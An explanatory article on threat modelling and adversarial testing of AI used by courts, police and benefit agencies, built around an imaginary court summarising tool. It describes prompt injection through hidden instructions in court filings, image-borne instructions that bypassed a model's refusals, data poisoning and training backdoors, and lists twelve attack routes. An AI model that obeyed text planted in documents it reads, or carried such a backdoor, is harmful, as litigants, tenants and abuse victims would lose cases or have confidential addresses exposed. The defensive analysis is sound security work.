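# Adversarial testing and threat modelling of AI in courts, policing and public services

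## AI in courts, policing and public services, and how it can be attacked

Adversarial testing of an AI system means attacking it, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. Before testing, defenders do threat modelling, which means writing down what they need to protect, who might attack it, and what those attackers can know and do. Both practices come from computer security. Courts, police forces and public agencies now have reason to adopt them, because they run AI on documents, images and records from people with a stake in the result, some of whom try to manipulate it. In 2026, judges in Brazil and the United States dealt with court filings containing hidden instructions for the court's AI.

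### What the systems do

Brazil has gone further than most countries in using AI in its courts. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Brazil* (2025), a survey of AI in the country's justice system, counts 140 predictive systems in the courts. They sort cases by type, group similar ones, detect mass litigation and forecast workloads. Newer tools write text. One is Galileu, which belongs to TRT4, the regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul. Galileu's tasks include sorting cases, summarising documents, preparing text that judges can use in their drafts, and anonymising files, according to the minutes of the court's AI committee, *Ata de reunião Subcomitê de Governança de Inteligência Artificial* (2026). TRT4 also describes a course that teaches its staff to use Galileu to triage labour appeals and draft the orders that decide whether an appeal may go forward.

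Brazil's Supreme Court launched a similar tool, MARIA, in December 2024. Correio da Manhã's *MARIA* (2024) lists three initial uses: drafting the short summaries that head judgments, writing reports on certain appeals, and answering a set list of questions about the opening petition in one class of case. The idea for the last use came from Galileu.

LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reported in 2026 that six Los Angeles judges and their research attorneys have been testing a tool from Learned Hand to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. The tool runs on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A court spokesperson said the tests covered only motions that judges had already decided, though the contract also allows tests on live cases. England announced its own test of AI in courts in June 2026. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports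 that AI will summarise Crown Court material and identify criminal cases that are ready for trial.

Police forces use AI to recognise faces and to write reports. *Police.AI*, a 2026 commentary from the London security think tank RUSI, says the British government is adding 40 vans with live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. Some American forces have software that turns body-camera audio into written reports. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* warns that such reports make it harder to tell an officer's testimony from the software's output, and notes that prosecutors in King County, Washington, said in 2024 that they would not accept them as evidence.

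Outside the justice system, benefit agencies use AI to check claimants' identities and pick out claims for investigation. Public bodies also put chatbots on their websites to answer questions about taxes, permits or visas.

### Classifiers and language models

Most of these systems use one of two kinds of model. The first, a classifier, assigns its input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "investigate" or "pay". Developers train it by collecting past cases that people have labelled, turning each case into numbers, and running a program that adjusts the model's internal weights until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model then scores new cases.

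Suppose a benefits agency ends up with a very simple model (the weights here are invented):

score = 0.5 × (other claims paid into the same bank account) + 0.3 × (changes of address in the past year)

The agency sends every claim that scores 2 or more to an investigator. If a claim shares its bank account with three others and the claimant has moved twice, it scores 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, so an investigator looks at it. Real models use many more inputs and much more complicated formulas, but they also turn numbers into a score, and an official chooses the threshold at which that score has consequences. None of the inputs measures honesty, and the claimant supplies some of them.

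Face recognition adds a step in which a neural network (a model with a very large number of weights) converts each picture of a face into a list of numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. Software then compares the list from the camera image with the lists from stored photographs and raises an alert when the similarity passes a threshold. Face recognition can make mistakes even without an attacker. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice recounts that police in Rio de Janeiro arrested a woman in 2019 after a camera in Copacabana matched her face to that of a suspect who was already serving a sentence.

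A language model works on text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens t₁, t₂, … tₙ, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next:

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, … tₙ)

The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Developers train the model first on a huge body of writing and then on examples of requests with good answers, so that the most likely continuation of a request is an answer. To summarise a filing, the court's software combines an instruction ("Summarise this document for a judge") and the text of the filing into one sequence, called the prompt, which the model then continues.

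### Four basic attacks

**Evasion** means altering an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. In the invented benefits model, a claimant who moves one of the other claims to a different bank account lowers the score to 1.6, and no investigator looks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a real case. ID.me, a company that checks identities for American state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. Showing a false or altered trait to a biometric sensor in this way is called a presentation attack. The figure covers only the attempts that ID.me noticed. Federal prosecutors said that another man, wearing various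 wigs, got fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

Much of the research on evasion concerns tiny changes to an image that an attacker calculates mathematically. Wigs and masks are cruder, and crude methods seem to be common in practice. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 doubtful samples from a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred pictures.

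**Data poisoning** means corrupting the data from which a model learns or retrieves information. Around 2016, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails to try to shift what its spam filter had learned, so that their later messages would get through. Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning difficult to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs control over the training process. In the real cases they describe, attackers gained that control by sending material to systems that kept learning from what outsiders sent in. Public services have roughly similar systems. Codex, a central store of Brazilian case files that can feed AI tools, held more than 386 million lawsuits in August 2025, and litigants wrote much of what is in such files. RUSI points out that police officers may also "poison" predictive policing tools unintentionally, by entering partial or wrong data.

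**Prompt injection** means placing text in a language model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has added a line, invisible on the page, that tells the model to approve the CV for interview. The candidate only has to send a document and needs no other access to the recruiter's system. Prompt injection has reached the courts in this form, as hidden instructions that software can read in a document but a human reader does not see.

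**Extraction of confidential data** means getting a system to reveal what its operator meant to keep private: records from its training data, documents it can look up, its instructions, or the workings of the model. The US Census Bureau studied how far an attacker could reconstruct individual people's answers from its published statistics, and the results led it to add mathematical privacy protection to the 2020 census. A membership inference attack establishes only whether a given person's record was in the training data, but even that is harmful if the data came from, say, child protection cases. Extraction can also help with evasion, because someone who has copied the model that flags benefit claims can test false claims on the copy until one passes.

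### Why a language model takes documents for instructions

Older software had a similar weakness, which engineers have largely fixed. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In the 1990s attackers discovered that they could type a command into an ordinary field, such as the box for a surname, and the database would run it. Engineers fixed this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database treats the surname as data and cannot run it, whatever it contains.

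A language model has no such separation. The court's instruction might be tokens 1 to 40 of the prompt and the filing tokens 41 to 9,000, but the model uses the same calculation over all 9,000 to predict the next token. A sentence in the filing that looks like an order therefore changes the probabilities just as the court's instruction does. Developers can reduce the risk by putting markers around the document, training the model to prioritise the operator's instructions, or scanning for suspicious text. David C describes these measures as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that does not make one. They make the model more likely to follow the right party's instructions, but they don't enforce the separation by rule, as SQL does. An attacker who tries enough wordings may find one that the model follows.

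David C argues that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection was. The argument rests on how current models work, so a different design could overturn it. An agency buying a tool today should still assume that some injections will succeed, limit what the tool can do when one does, and look for another use for the technology if it cannot accept the remaining risk.

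### How public services differ from commercial ones

Courts, like email providers, take in material from strangers, but a court generally cannot discard a filing it distrusts, because the person who sent it may have a right to a hearing. The volume of filings also grows every year. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford University researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection, filed in two California counties in 2026. Heavier caseloads make automatic summaries more attractive, and each summary gives the document's writer a chance to manipulate the system that produces it.

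The parties are often also opponents. When a litigant cheats a court's AI, a particular person on the other side loses a home, a child or money, whereas a candidate who cheats a recruiter's AI harms the recruiter and rivals who will never know. Having opponents helps those defending the AI, because the other side's lawyers check every filing for faults, but nobody does this for benefit claims or visa applications.

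People cannot opt out of these systems by going elsewhere, as a bank customer who dislikes a chatbot can. A defendant has no choice of court and may not know that AI is involved. According to LAist, officials in Los Angeles and in Riverside County, which is testing the same product, refused to tell reporters whether plaintiffs knew about the tests. Judges in Brazil may decide whether to disclose in a ruling that generative AI helped draft it.

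The Los Angeles contract allows the AI to be used later on motions to exclude evidence from criminal trials and on requests from convicted people to reopen their cases. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, worried about outcomes such as "someone has gone to prison who shouldn't have" or a guilty person going free. Errors in benefits decisions deprive people of income, and errors in immigration decisions deprive them of legal status.

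Official risk ratings do not always reflect how exposed a tool is to attack. CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), the rules of Brazil's National Council of Justice for AI in the courts, requires each court to grade its tools by factors such as their effect on fundamental rights, their complexity, their uses and the amount of sensitive data they handle. The factors it names do not include who wrote the text that goes into the tool. Under these rules, TRT4 rated Galileu low risk, on condition that a human supervises it, and rated open-ended chat tools such as Google's Gemini high risk. These ratings make sense if the concern is a judge letting a chatbot weigh the evidence. For prompt injection, the order could well be reversed, because a tool that summarises filings constantly takes in text from litigants.

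### An imaginary court tool

The running example here is a made-up system that combines functions real courts already use or are testing. In it, a trial court that hears housing, family and employment cases receives about 400 filings a day through an online portal from lawyers, public agencies and people without a lawyer. Software extracts the text from each file. A language model receives that text with the court's standing instruction and writes a half-page summary of who is asking for what, on what grounds and by what date. To write the summary, the model can look up earlier documents in the same case, including some that one party may not see, such as one giving the address of a woman who has left a violent husband.

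A classifier then scores the text of the filing for urgency, and the tool suggests "urgent" or "ordinary". The developers trained the classifier on five years of clerks' decisions, and every three months they retrain it with the clerks' latest corrections. A clerk sees the summary and the suggestion, can open the filing itself, and confirms or changes the label. The portal then sends the summary to all parties so they can point out mistakes. Urgent filings reach a judge the same day, with the summary on top, while ordinary ones wait about three weeks.

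The tool does not decide cases or issue orders, and it would probably count as low risk under the Brazilian rules. But if a tenant faces eviction in a week and their request to stop it goes into the ordinary queue, a judge will not see it until two weeks after they have lost the flat.

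## What a threat model is, and who counts as an attacker

A threat model is a structured statement of what an organisation wants to protect (its assets), who is likely to attack it, and what those attackers can know and do. GDS's *Threat Modelling*, a guide for developers in the British government, defines a threat as an action that causes "denial, alteration or disclosure" of an asset, such as a database or the integrity of what people enter in a web form.

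### The parts of a threat model

In the imaginary court tool, one asset is the confidential address of the woman who has left a violent husband. He is the attacker, and his goal is to learn where she lives. He has good access because, as a party to the case, he can file documents that the language model has to read, and the portal sends him every summary. He knows almost nothing about the model, though he learns a little from each summary about what the model picks up.

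The threat model also needs to list the court's assumptions, which are the things it relies on without checking. The court may assume that the tool never copies confidential details into a summary, and that a clerk would notice if it did. If the tool does copy the address, only the clerk can keep it from the husband.

Writing this down reveals a design fault before any testing. The portal is a trust boundary, a point where material from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of a system. Another boundary should separate the husband's filings from the document that gives her address, but the tool may read both in the same prompt and then write a text that goes to him.

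The NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attackers by what they want, what they know and what they control. An attacker may want to stop other people from using a system, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can only use the system as the public does, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. In the imaginary court, the clerks control the labels. A litigant controls the input and a small part of the training data, because the court retrains its classifier on past filings.

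British government guidance splits the work into two stages. Specialists first write a threat assessment. According to Government Security Group's *Sourcing a threat assessment*, it should rate each likely attacker from very low to very high and describe their motivation, intent and capability. In the second stage, set out in the group's *Performing threat modelling*, people who know the service meet in workshops to map its components and trust boundaries and ask what could go wrong. They repeat this when the design changes or a new threat appears.

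### What other checks find and miss

Agencies already check their AI tools in other ways and may think those checks cover attacks. The table applies four kinds of check to the imaginary court tool, using invented figures.

| Check | Question | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General risk assessment | What could go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? | The supplier could go bankrupt, or the portal could fail on a busy day | The steps by which the husband could get the address, unless someone has already worked them out |
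| Accuracy test | How often is the tool right about past filings? | Summaries omit the deadline in 3% of filings, mostly poor scans | Filings that people write to mislead the tool, because earlier litigants did not know it would read theirs |
| Bias audit | Do mistakes affect some groups more than others? | The tool labels as "ordinary" 4% of urgent requests from lawyers and 11% of those from people without one | A landlord who causes such mistakes on purpose |
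| Threat model | Who would want the tool to fail, and how could they make it fail? | The landlord could plant an instruction in an earlier document, which the tool reads when it summarises the tenant's request | The 11%, because nobody is attacking |

The 3% error rate from the accuracy test is an estimate for ordinary filings, and it can be too low when someone exploits the tool's weaknesses. A landlord's lawyer who learns that the tool handles poor scans badly can submit a poor scan every time.

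In practice the categories overlap. Government Security Group wants threat modellers to consider unintended failures, whereas NIST leaves plain inaccuracy out of its catalogue of attacks. A risk assessment should follow the threat model and draw on it, because it can only cover attacks that somebody has thought of. In British policing, Police Digital Service's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment v1.0* (2025) includes security risks at every stage of a tool's life.

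### Attackers particular to public services

Standard lists of attackers are a poor guide here. A court that copied them would leave out the people with the most obvious reason to cheat, the parties to its cases. Government Security Group's examples are investigative journalists, hacktivists, cyber criminals, disgruntled employees and organised criminals. Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model* (2026) identifies 14 threats to a fictional service that pays grants to small firms. Users might steal a login, upload malware or redirect a payment, but no applicant tries to manipulate the assessment of their own application.

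**Litigants and lawyers** want to win, or at least to gain time, and the court has to accept their documents. Their resources vary widely. A tenant without a lawyer may only ever see one of the tool's summaries, while a firm that files hundreds of eviction claims a year can compare hundreds and work out what affects them. Lawyers risk more than litigants because they can be struck off.

**Suspects** want to avoid arrest or conviction, and what they control is mostly their appearance, movements and words. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) discusses American police guidelines for spotting drug couriers on motorways. Officers looked for a key ring with a single key, fast-food bags and an air freshener. A drug ring that learns the list can tell its drivers to carry more keys and throw away the bags. Large drug rings can learn it most easily, since they know where police have stopped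 their drivers. The searches then fall more heavily on petty criminals and innocent motorists.

**Claimants** need money, often quickly, and supply the forms, photographs and bank details that an agency's tools examine. Few have the time or skill for anything more elaborate than a false statement. They also risk losing the income they live on.

**Organised fraudsters** also want money, but they can treat each claim as an experiment. With several hundred stolen identities, a gang can submit many variants of a claim and see which ones the agency pays. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically fool a classifier in fewer than 1,000 tries, a number a single claimant never gets near. Researchers see the result of each try immediately, whereas a gang is slowed considerably if the agency takes weeks over each claim.

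**Insiders** such as clerks, officers and IT administrators may act to earn a bribe, help a relative, settle a grudge or just reduce their workload. They already have access that outsiders must gain. In the imaginary court, a clerk who keeps labelling requests from one landlord's tenants "ordinary" delays those cases immediately, and the classifier may learn to label them the same way when it is next retrained. The Government Cyber Unit example includes an official who denies having authorised a grant, and users who delete logs to hide what they did.

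**Suppliers** have access to the model itself, and NIST notes that a supplier could add malicious code to it. A company might also act from the more ordinary motive of keeping its contract, by tuning its product to the court's acceptance test or keeping quiet about a flaw. Its employees may act for themselves, for example by copying data from the cloud service that hosts the tool.

**Foreign states** have the most money and skill of any attacker. They probably have little interest in a housing dispute, but they may want asylum files, which may contain a dissident's address and the names of relatives still in the home country. A state could break into the network, get in through a supplier or pay somebody who already has a case before the court.

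None of these people has to attack the AI. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers exploit the weakest link in a system, whether or not it involves AI. The violent husband might find it easier to phone the court and pretend to be his wife's lawyer.

### Whether the agency belongs on the list

Suppose a detective already believes a certain man committed a robbery. A face recognition search does not return the man's picture, so the detective crops and brightens the camera image and searches again until it does. A suspect who wears a disguise manipulates the same system to avoid a match.

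Bambauer and Zarsky give an older and much worse example, police torture. Courts treat a confession as strong evidence of guilt, and police who torture a suspect manufacture that evidence. Bambauer and Zarsky call this "gaming by the state", although their definition of gaming covers only what the subject of a decision does.

There are two good objections to listing the agency as an attacker. The first is that it owns the system and may lawfully decide how it works. If a benefits office lowers its threshold and investigates twice as many people, claimants may suffer, but this is a policy decision that they can challenge through appeals, the courts or an election. The second is that managers are unlikely to approve a document that names them as attackers.

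Whether the detective counts as an attacker depends on which assets the threat model lists. Sinha and colleagues observe that traditional security testing focuses mainly on harm to organisations. If the list contains only the police force's data and reputation, the detective does no damage unless the misconduct is discovered and harms the force's reputation. If the list includes the suspect's right to a fair identification, the detective is an insider attacking that right. Individual officials who steer a tool against the rules therefore belong in the model. An institution's open policies need a different kind of scrutiny, and its secret misconduct needs outside investigators. Defence lawyers or an inspectorate could write their own threat model, with the police force as the attacker.

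### Gaming, persuasion and attack

Litigants are supposed to try to influence courts, so a threat model needs to distinguish attacks from advocacy. Bambauer and Zarsky define gaming as a deliberate change that alters an algorithm's estimate without altering the quality its designers want to measure. If a health insurer rewards exercise, a customer who straps their fitness tracker to a dog is gaming the insurer, but one who starts running is not, because running improves their health.

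They use the word neutrally and describe four tactics. People can avoid the algorithm altogether, as smugglers do when they take a road without checkpoints. They can change their conduct, or falsify what they report. They can also flood the system with misleading data. In 2016 more than a million Facebook users marked themselves as present at the Standing Rock protest in North Dakota, after a rumour that police were using the site to identify protesters. Courts faced a similar problem before they used AI, when some litigants edited Wikipedia entries in the hope of influencing how a judge would define a term.

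Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that people can game algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, even when they know a good deal about how the algorithms work. Much depends on how closely the measured factors match what really matters, and how easily people can alter them. A bailiff's dated notice is close to what makes a housing case urgent and is hard to alter without forgery, whereas anyone can type the word "urgent". A tool that reads free text gives litigants many chances to add wording like this, so the imaginary court probably has more room for gaming than the paper's general conclusion suggests.

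Consider four things that a tenant's lawyer might do there:

1. The lawyer writes a clear brief, with the eviction date in the first sentence.
2. The lawyer notices that the summaries ignore footnotes, and moves the date into the main text.
3. The lawyer repeats "risk of eviction" forty times, although no eviction can happen for two months.
4. The lawyer hides a line in the document that tells the tool to label the request "urgent".

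A literal reading of the definition of gaming includes even the clear brief, because good writing raises the score without bringing the eviction any closer. But clear writing also makes the tool's estimate more accurate, and it helps a human reader just as much. Moving the footnote is also harmless in itself, though it favours lawyers who have seen enough summaries to know the trick. Bambauer and Zarsky likewise argue that people with money and education are usually better placed to game a system, citing American pupils who take courses in how to beat university entrance tests.

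The repeated phrase is harder to classify. Every word is visible and arguably true, but the repetition may move the request ahead of one from somebody who will lose their home next week.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), the official guidance for England and Wales, condemns such hidden lines, which it calls "white text", as a form of "fake material". Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* quotes the passage.

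### Whether only concealment makes it an attack

One could draw the line at hiding. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Parties may try to influence a court through anything they openly put before it.
2. If text is visible, the clerk, the judge and the other side can read it, then discount it or answer it.
3. Hidden text can influence the court's tool while denying them that chance.
4. An attempt to influence a court is an attack if, and only if, it denies them that chance.

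Under this rule, only the one with the hidden line among the four filings is an attack. Software can apply the rule by comparing the text in a file with what appears on the page, so nobody has to decide how much emphasis is too much.

The second premise is the weakest. The imaginary court receives 400 filings a day, and a clerk who trusts the summaries will not read a 200-page annex. Quite possibly nobody will notice a command to the AI printed in ordinary black type on page 180. CIJMG, the intelligence centre of the courts in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, seems to have run into this difficulty. *O Fenômeno do Prompt Oculto como Nova Modalidade de Litigância de Má-Fé* (CIJMG, 2026) defines the offence in terms of hidden commands, yet its list of hiding places includes image captions, bibliographic references and the ends of long documents, all of which a reader could look at. It also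 suggests a standing instruction telling the court's AI to disregard commands from the parties, whether "hidden or express".

A test based on concealment alone would also catch innocent people, because scanned documents often carry an invisible layer of searchable text and many files contain hidden picture descriptions for blind readers. The fourth premise excludes these cases only because it is limited to attempts to influence the court, so the judge still has to consider intent. CIJMG advises judges to ask a party whether a petition contains a hidden prompt before imposing one of the available fines, the one for an act against the dignity of justice.

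A better test is whether the words are addressed to a human reader or to the AI system. "The bailiffs come on Friday" gives any reader a reason to hurry. A sentence telling an AI system what to write gives a human reader no reason to believe anything, so it is an attack whether it appears on page 180 or in white type. Hiding it is strong evidence of bad intent and makes it harder to catch. This test still leaves out the forty repetitions, and a court would struggle to punish a lawyer for them. But defenders need a wider definition of an attack than disciplinary bodies do, and the threat model should include the repetitions because they can put the wrong case at the front of the queue.

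Intent matters much more for punishment. CIJMG separates lawyers who negligently file precedents that a chatbot invented from those who deliberately plant instructions. Judges may fine both for litigating in bad faith and report them to the bar. For deliberate manipulation, they may also impose the fine for an act against the dignity of justice and inform prosecutors, since the conduct could be the crime of procedural fraud. An invented precedent can reach the court's summary even when there is no attacker, so the court should test its tool on filings that contain invented precedents. Unlike an attacker, however, a negligent lawyer has no reason to study the court's defences and try again.

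## Listing the attack routes

An attack route is a sequence of steps an attacker could take to reach a goal against a system. To find these routes, defenders diagram how data moves through the system, mark the trust boundaries, and ask at each point what could go wrong. They then arrange the answers in an attack tree, which separates the steps an attacker must combine from those that are alternatives.

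### Drawing the system

Engineers list attack routes using a data-flow diagram, which dates from the 1970s. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five parts. External entities are people or systems outside the owner's control. Processes change or redirect data, data stores keep it, and data flows carry it between the other parts. The fifth part is the trust boundary, which Shostack + Friends Blog, a site about threat modelling, calls the critical addition to the original diagrams. For AI systems, *AI Risk Assessment via Threat Modelling* recommends adding the training data, the retraining process and outside suppliers.

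In the imaginary court tool, the data moves like this:

1. A party or lawyer uploads a file to the portal.
2. Software extracts the text. If the file is a scan, the software has to recognise the letters in a picture.
3. The portal stores the file and its text in a database of case documents.
4. The tool retrieves earlier documents from the same case, combines them with the new text and the court's standing instruction, and sends this prompt to the language model, which runs on a supplier's computers.
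5. The model returns a summary. Separately, the classifier scores the extracted text for urgency.
6. A clerk looks at the summary and the suggested label, and confirms or changes the label.
7. The portal sends the summary to the parties. The judge gets the filing and the summary, sooner if the label is "urgent".
8. Every three months, the developers retrain the classifier on the clerks' labels.

Besides the portal, the diagram shows trust boundaries at step 4, where court documents go to a supplier, and at step 7, where the summary goes to the parties. The boundary in the database is less obvious, because a landlord's annex is stored there beside the court's own orders and the tool retrieves both in the same way. If the court only draws a boundary around its own network, the annex falls on the trusted side, even though the landlord wrote it. For a system that reads text, the boundary has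 to depend on who wrote the text, regardless of where the court stores it.

The extracted text also goes to two models, a language model and a classifier. The language model may follow a hidden instruction to treat the request as urgent. The classifier cannot follow instructions, but its score may rise if the hidden text contains words that were common in past urgent filings. The court therefore needs to assess the risk to each model separately.

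### Asking what could go wrong

Microsoft used to ask its engineers to brainstorm at this stage. It found that brainstorming worked much better with some structure, so it chose STRIDE, an acronym for six categories of threat. The definitions below come from Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, and the questions apply them to the prompt in step 4.

| Category | Meaning | Question about the prompt |
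|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Can text in a filing pass for the court's own instruction? |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Could someone at the supplier alter the prompt before the model reads it? |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | Does the court keep a record of which documents went into each prompt? |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Does the prompt include documents that some readers of the summary may not see? |
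| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Can one party's 5,000-page annex crowd out everything else? |
| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | Can a litigant's text make the tool fetch documents that the litigant could not open? |

Analysts repeat the questions for every part of the diagram, or for every flow between two parts. Most of the answers will be dull, but answering every question can reveal threats that analysts might otherwise miss. Few people would think of repudiation on their own, for example, but without a record of the prompts the court could never establish whether a landlord's annex had influenced a summary.

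STRIDE predates language models and fits them imperfectly. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a paper on threats to AI systems that use outside tools, points out that frameworks of this kind assume predictable software and don't naturally cover attacks on a model's reasoning. It still sorts threats into STRIDE's six categories. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) also keeps the categories, but reinterprets each one for language models. The lawyer who writes "risk of eviction" forty times fits none of the six, because the lawyer has a valid login, changes nobody else's data and gains no new permissions.

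### What the catalogues add

Lists of known attacks on AI can fill some of these gaps. The NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks partly by when they happen in a model's life, which helps analysts notice the retraining in step 8. Its index also puts indirect prompt injection, where the instruction arrives in material the system processes, under all three of the attackers' goals described earlier. In the court tool, an instruction in a single annex could leave the summary blank, remove the eviction date, or reveal a confidential address. These belong in the list as separate routes because different people would want each outcome and different defences stop them.

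ATLAS is a public database of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government. It divides an attack into tactics, which are stages such as reconnaissance, and techniques, which are the methods an attacker uses at each stage. Its entries come from real attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams (MITRE, 2023). One case involved a foreign tax authority's face recognition system and losses of more than $77 million. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a recent project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, and users can filter techniques by whether they are emerging or mature. Dividing attacks into stages is useful for the court because it includes an attacker's preparation, such as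 a law firm comparing the summaries of its own ordinary filings.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks the main risks for applications that use language models. SC Media gives the order in the 2026 list:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs)
4. Supply chain risks
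5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the databases from which many models retrieve documents)
10. Improper output handling

The last two are easy to overlook in the court tool. They concern the retrieval in step 4 and the portal in step 7, which sends out whatever the model wrote.

OWASP (2026) compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents. The experts put prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop it, so few successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few people were trying, or if victims didn't notice,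 which seems quite likely where the only symptom is a slightly wrong summary. The disagreement doesn't matter much for a list of routes, which should include any route that is possible. How often attackers use prompt injection matters later, when the court decides what to fix first.

### Twelve routes against the court tool

Going through the diagram with STRIDE and the catalogues might give the court a list like this:

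1. Someone steals the tenant's login and files a letter withdrawing the request to stop the eviction.
2. A party uploads a file in which the text that the software extracts differs from the page that a clerk sees, so the tool and the clerk work from different documents.
3. A landlord has to submit a damaging letter and sends a very poor scan. The software loses most of the words, and the summary leaves the letter out.
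4. A party puts an instruction to the model in a new filing, and the judge reads a summary that makes the party's case look stronger than it is.
5. A landlord puts an instruction in an annex. Weeks later the tenant asks the court to stop the eviction, the tool retrieves the annex, and the summary of the tenant's request omits the eviction date.
6. The violent husband gets his wife's address from a summary.
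7. A lawyer fills a routine request with words that the classifier associates with urgency.
8. A clerk labels requests from one landlord's tenants "ordinary" until the retrained classifier does the same.
9. A party files thousands of pages just before a deadline. Processing slows down, and hurried clerks confirm labels without opening the filings.
10. The court buys a model that somebody tampered with during training, so that it favours any filing containing a certain phrase.
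11. An employee of the supplier, or one of the court's own IT administrators, changes the standing instruction or copies confidential documents.
12. The tool is down, so a clerk pastes a filing into a public chatbot. An instruction in the filing then reaches a system that has none of the court's protections.

A change to the tool can make one attack route harder and open another. If the court let a model read pictures of the pages, the model and the clerk would see the same thing, which would make route 2 harder. But pictures can also contain instructions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft test of a model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image.

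Route 10 is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number needed did not grow with the size of the model. This makes the route harder to dismiss, although planting any backdoor at all is probably much easier than planting a reliable preference for one side in housing cases. The court cannot find a backdoor by reading the model's code, because the behaviour is in the weights, so it has to rely on the supplier's controls over training data and on its own tests.

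Several of the routes, such as the stolen login, need no knowledge of AI, so AI specialists might leave them out. Ordinary security testers might leave out the rest. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. None of the papers on conventional teams reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning for or exploiting flaws in ordinary software. The court's workshop needs both kinds of specialist, as well as a clerk who knows how the court runs when it is busy.

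### Drawing one goal as a tree

The security engineer Bruce Schneier popularised the attack tree, which arranges such steps with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below (*Attack Trees*, 1999). In his example, a thief who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange beforehand for the safe to be installed improperly. Any one of these is enough, so the goal is an OR node. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination in it, so eavesdropping is an AND node.

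Route 6 concerns the wife's address. With the husband's goal at the top, it becomes one branch of a larger tree:

```
GOAL: the husband learns the address (any of A, B, C or D)
|
|-- A. He reads it in a summary (A1 and A2 and A3)
|     |-- A1. The tool retrieves the confidential document
|     |-- A2. The model copies the address (either)
|     |     |-- A2a. by mistake
|     |     |-- A2b. because text in his filing asks for it
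|     |-- A3. The clerk does not remove it
|
|-- B. An insider tells him (either)
|     |-- B1. a court employee
|     |-- B2. an employee of the supplier
|
|-- C. He uses her lawyer's account (C1 and C2)
|     |-- C1. He steals the lawyer's password
|     |-- C2. The account can open the document
|
|-- D. He phones, posing as her lawyer (D1 and D2)
      |-- D1. A clerk believes him
      |-- D2. The clerk reads out the address
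```

Schneier then marks each step at the bottom as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is possible if any of the steps below it is, and an AND node only if all of them are. For branch A this gives:

A = A1 and (A2a or A2b) and A3

If the court bought a filter that caught every instruction in a filing, A2b would become impossible, but the branch would stay open because the model could still copy the address by mistake. If the court instead prevents the tool from retrieving confidential documents for any summary that goes to the parties, A1 becomes impossible and so does the whole branch, whatever the husband writes. A step should be marked "impossible" only if software rules it out in this way, and no real filter rules out prompt injection.

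Branches B, C and D remain, and they don't involve the model. Schneier found something similar when he drew a tree for PGP, an email encryption program. Attackers had much easier options than breaking the encryption, such as recording what the victim typed, yet people worried about the length of the keys. The court could spend its whole budget on preventing prompt injection and still disclose the address over the phone. Schneier also assigns costs to the steps so that defenders can rank the routes.

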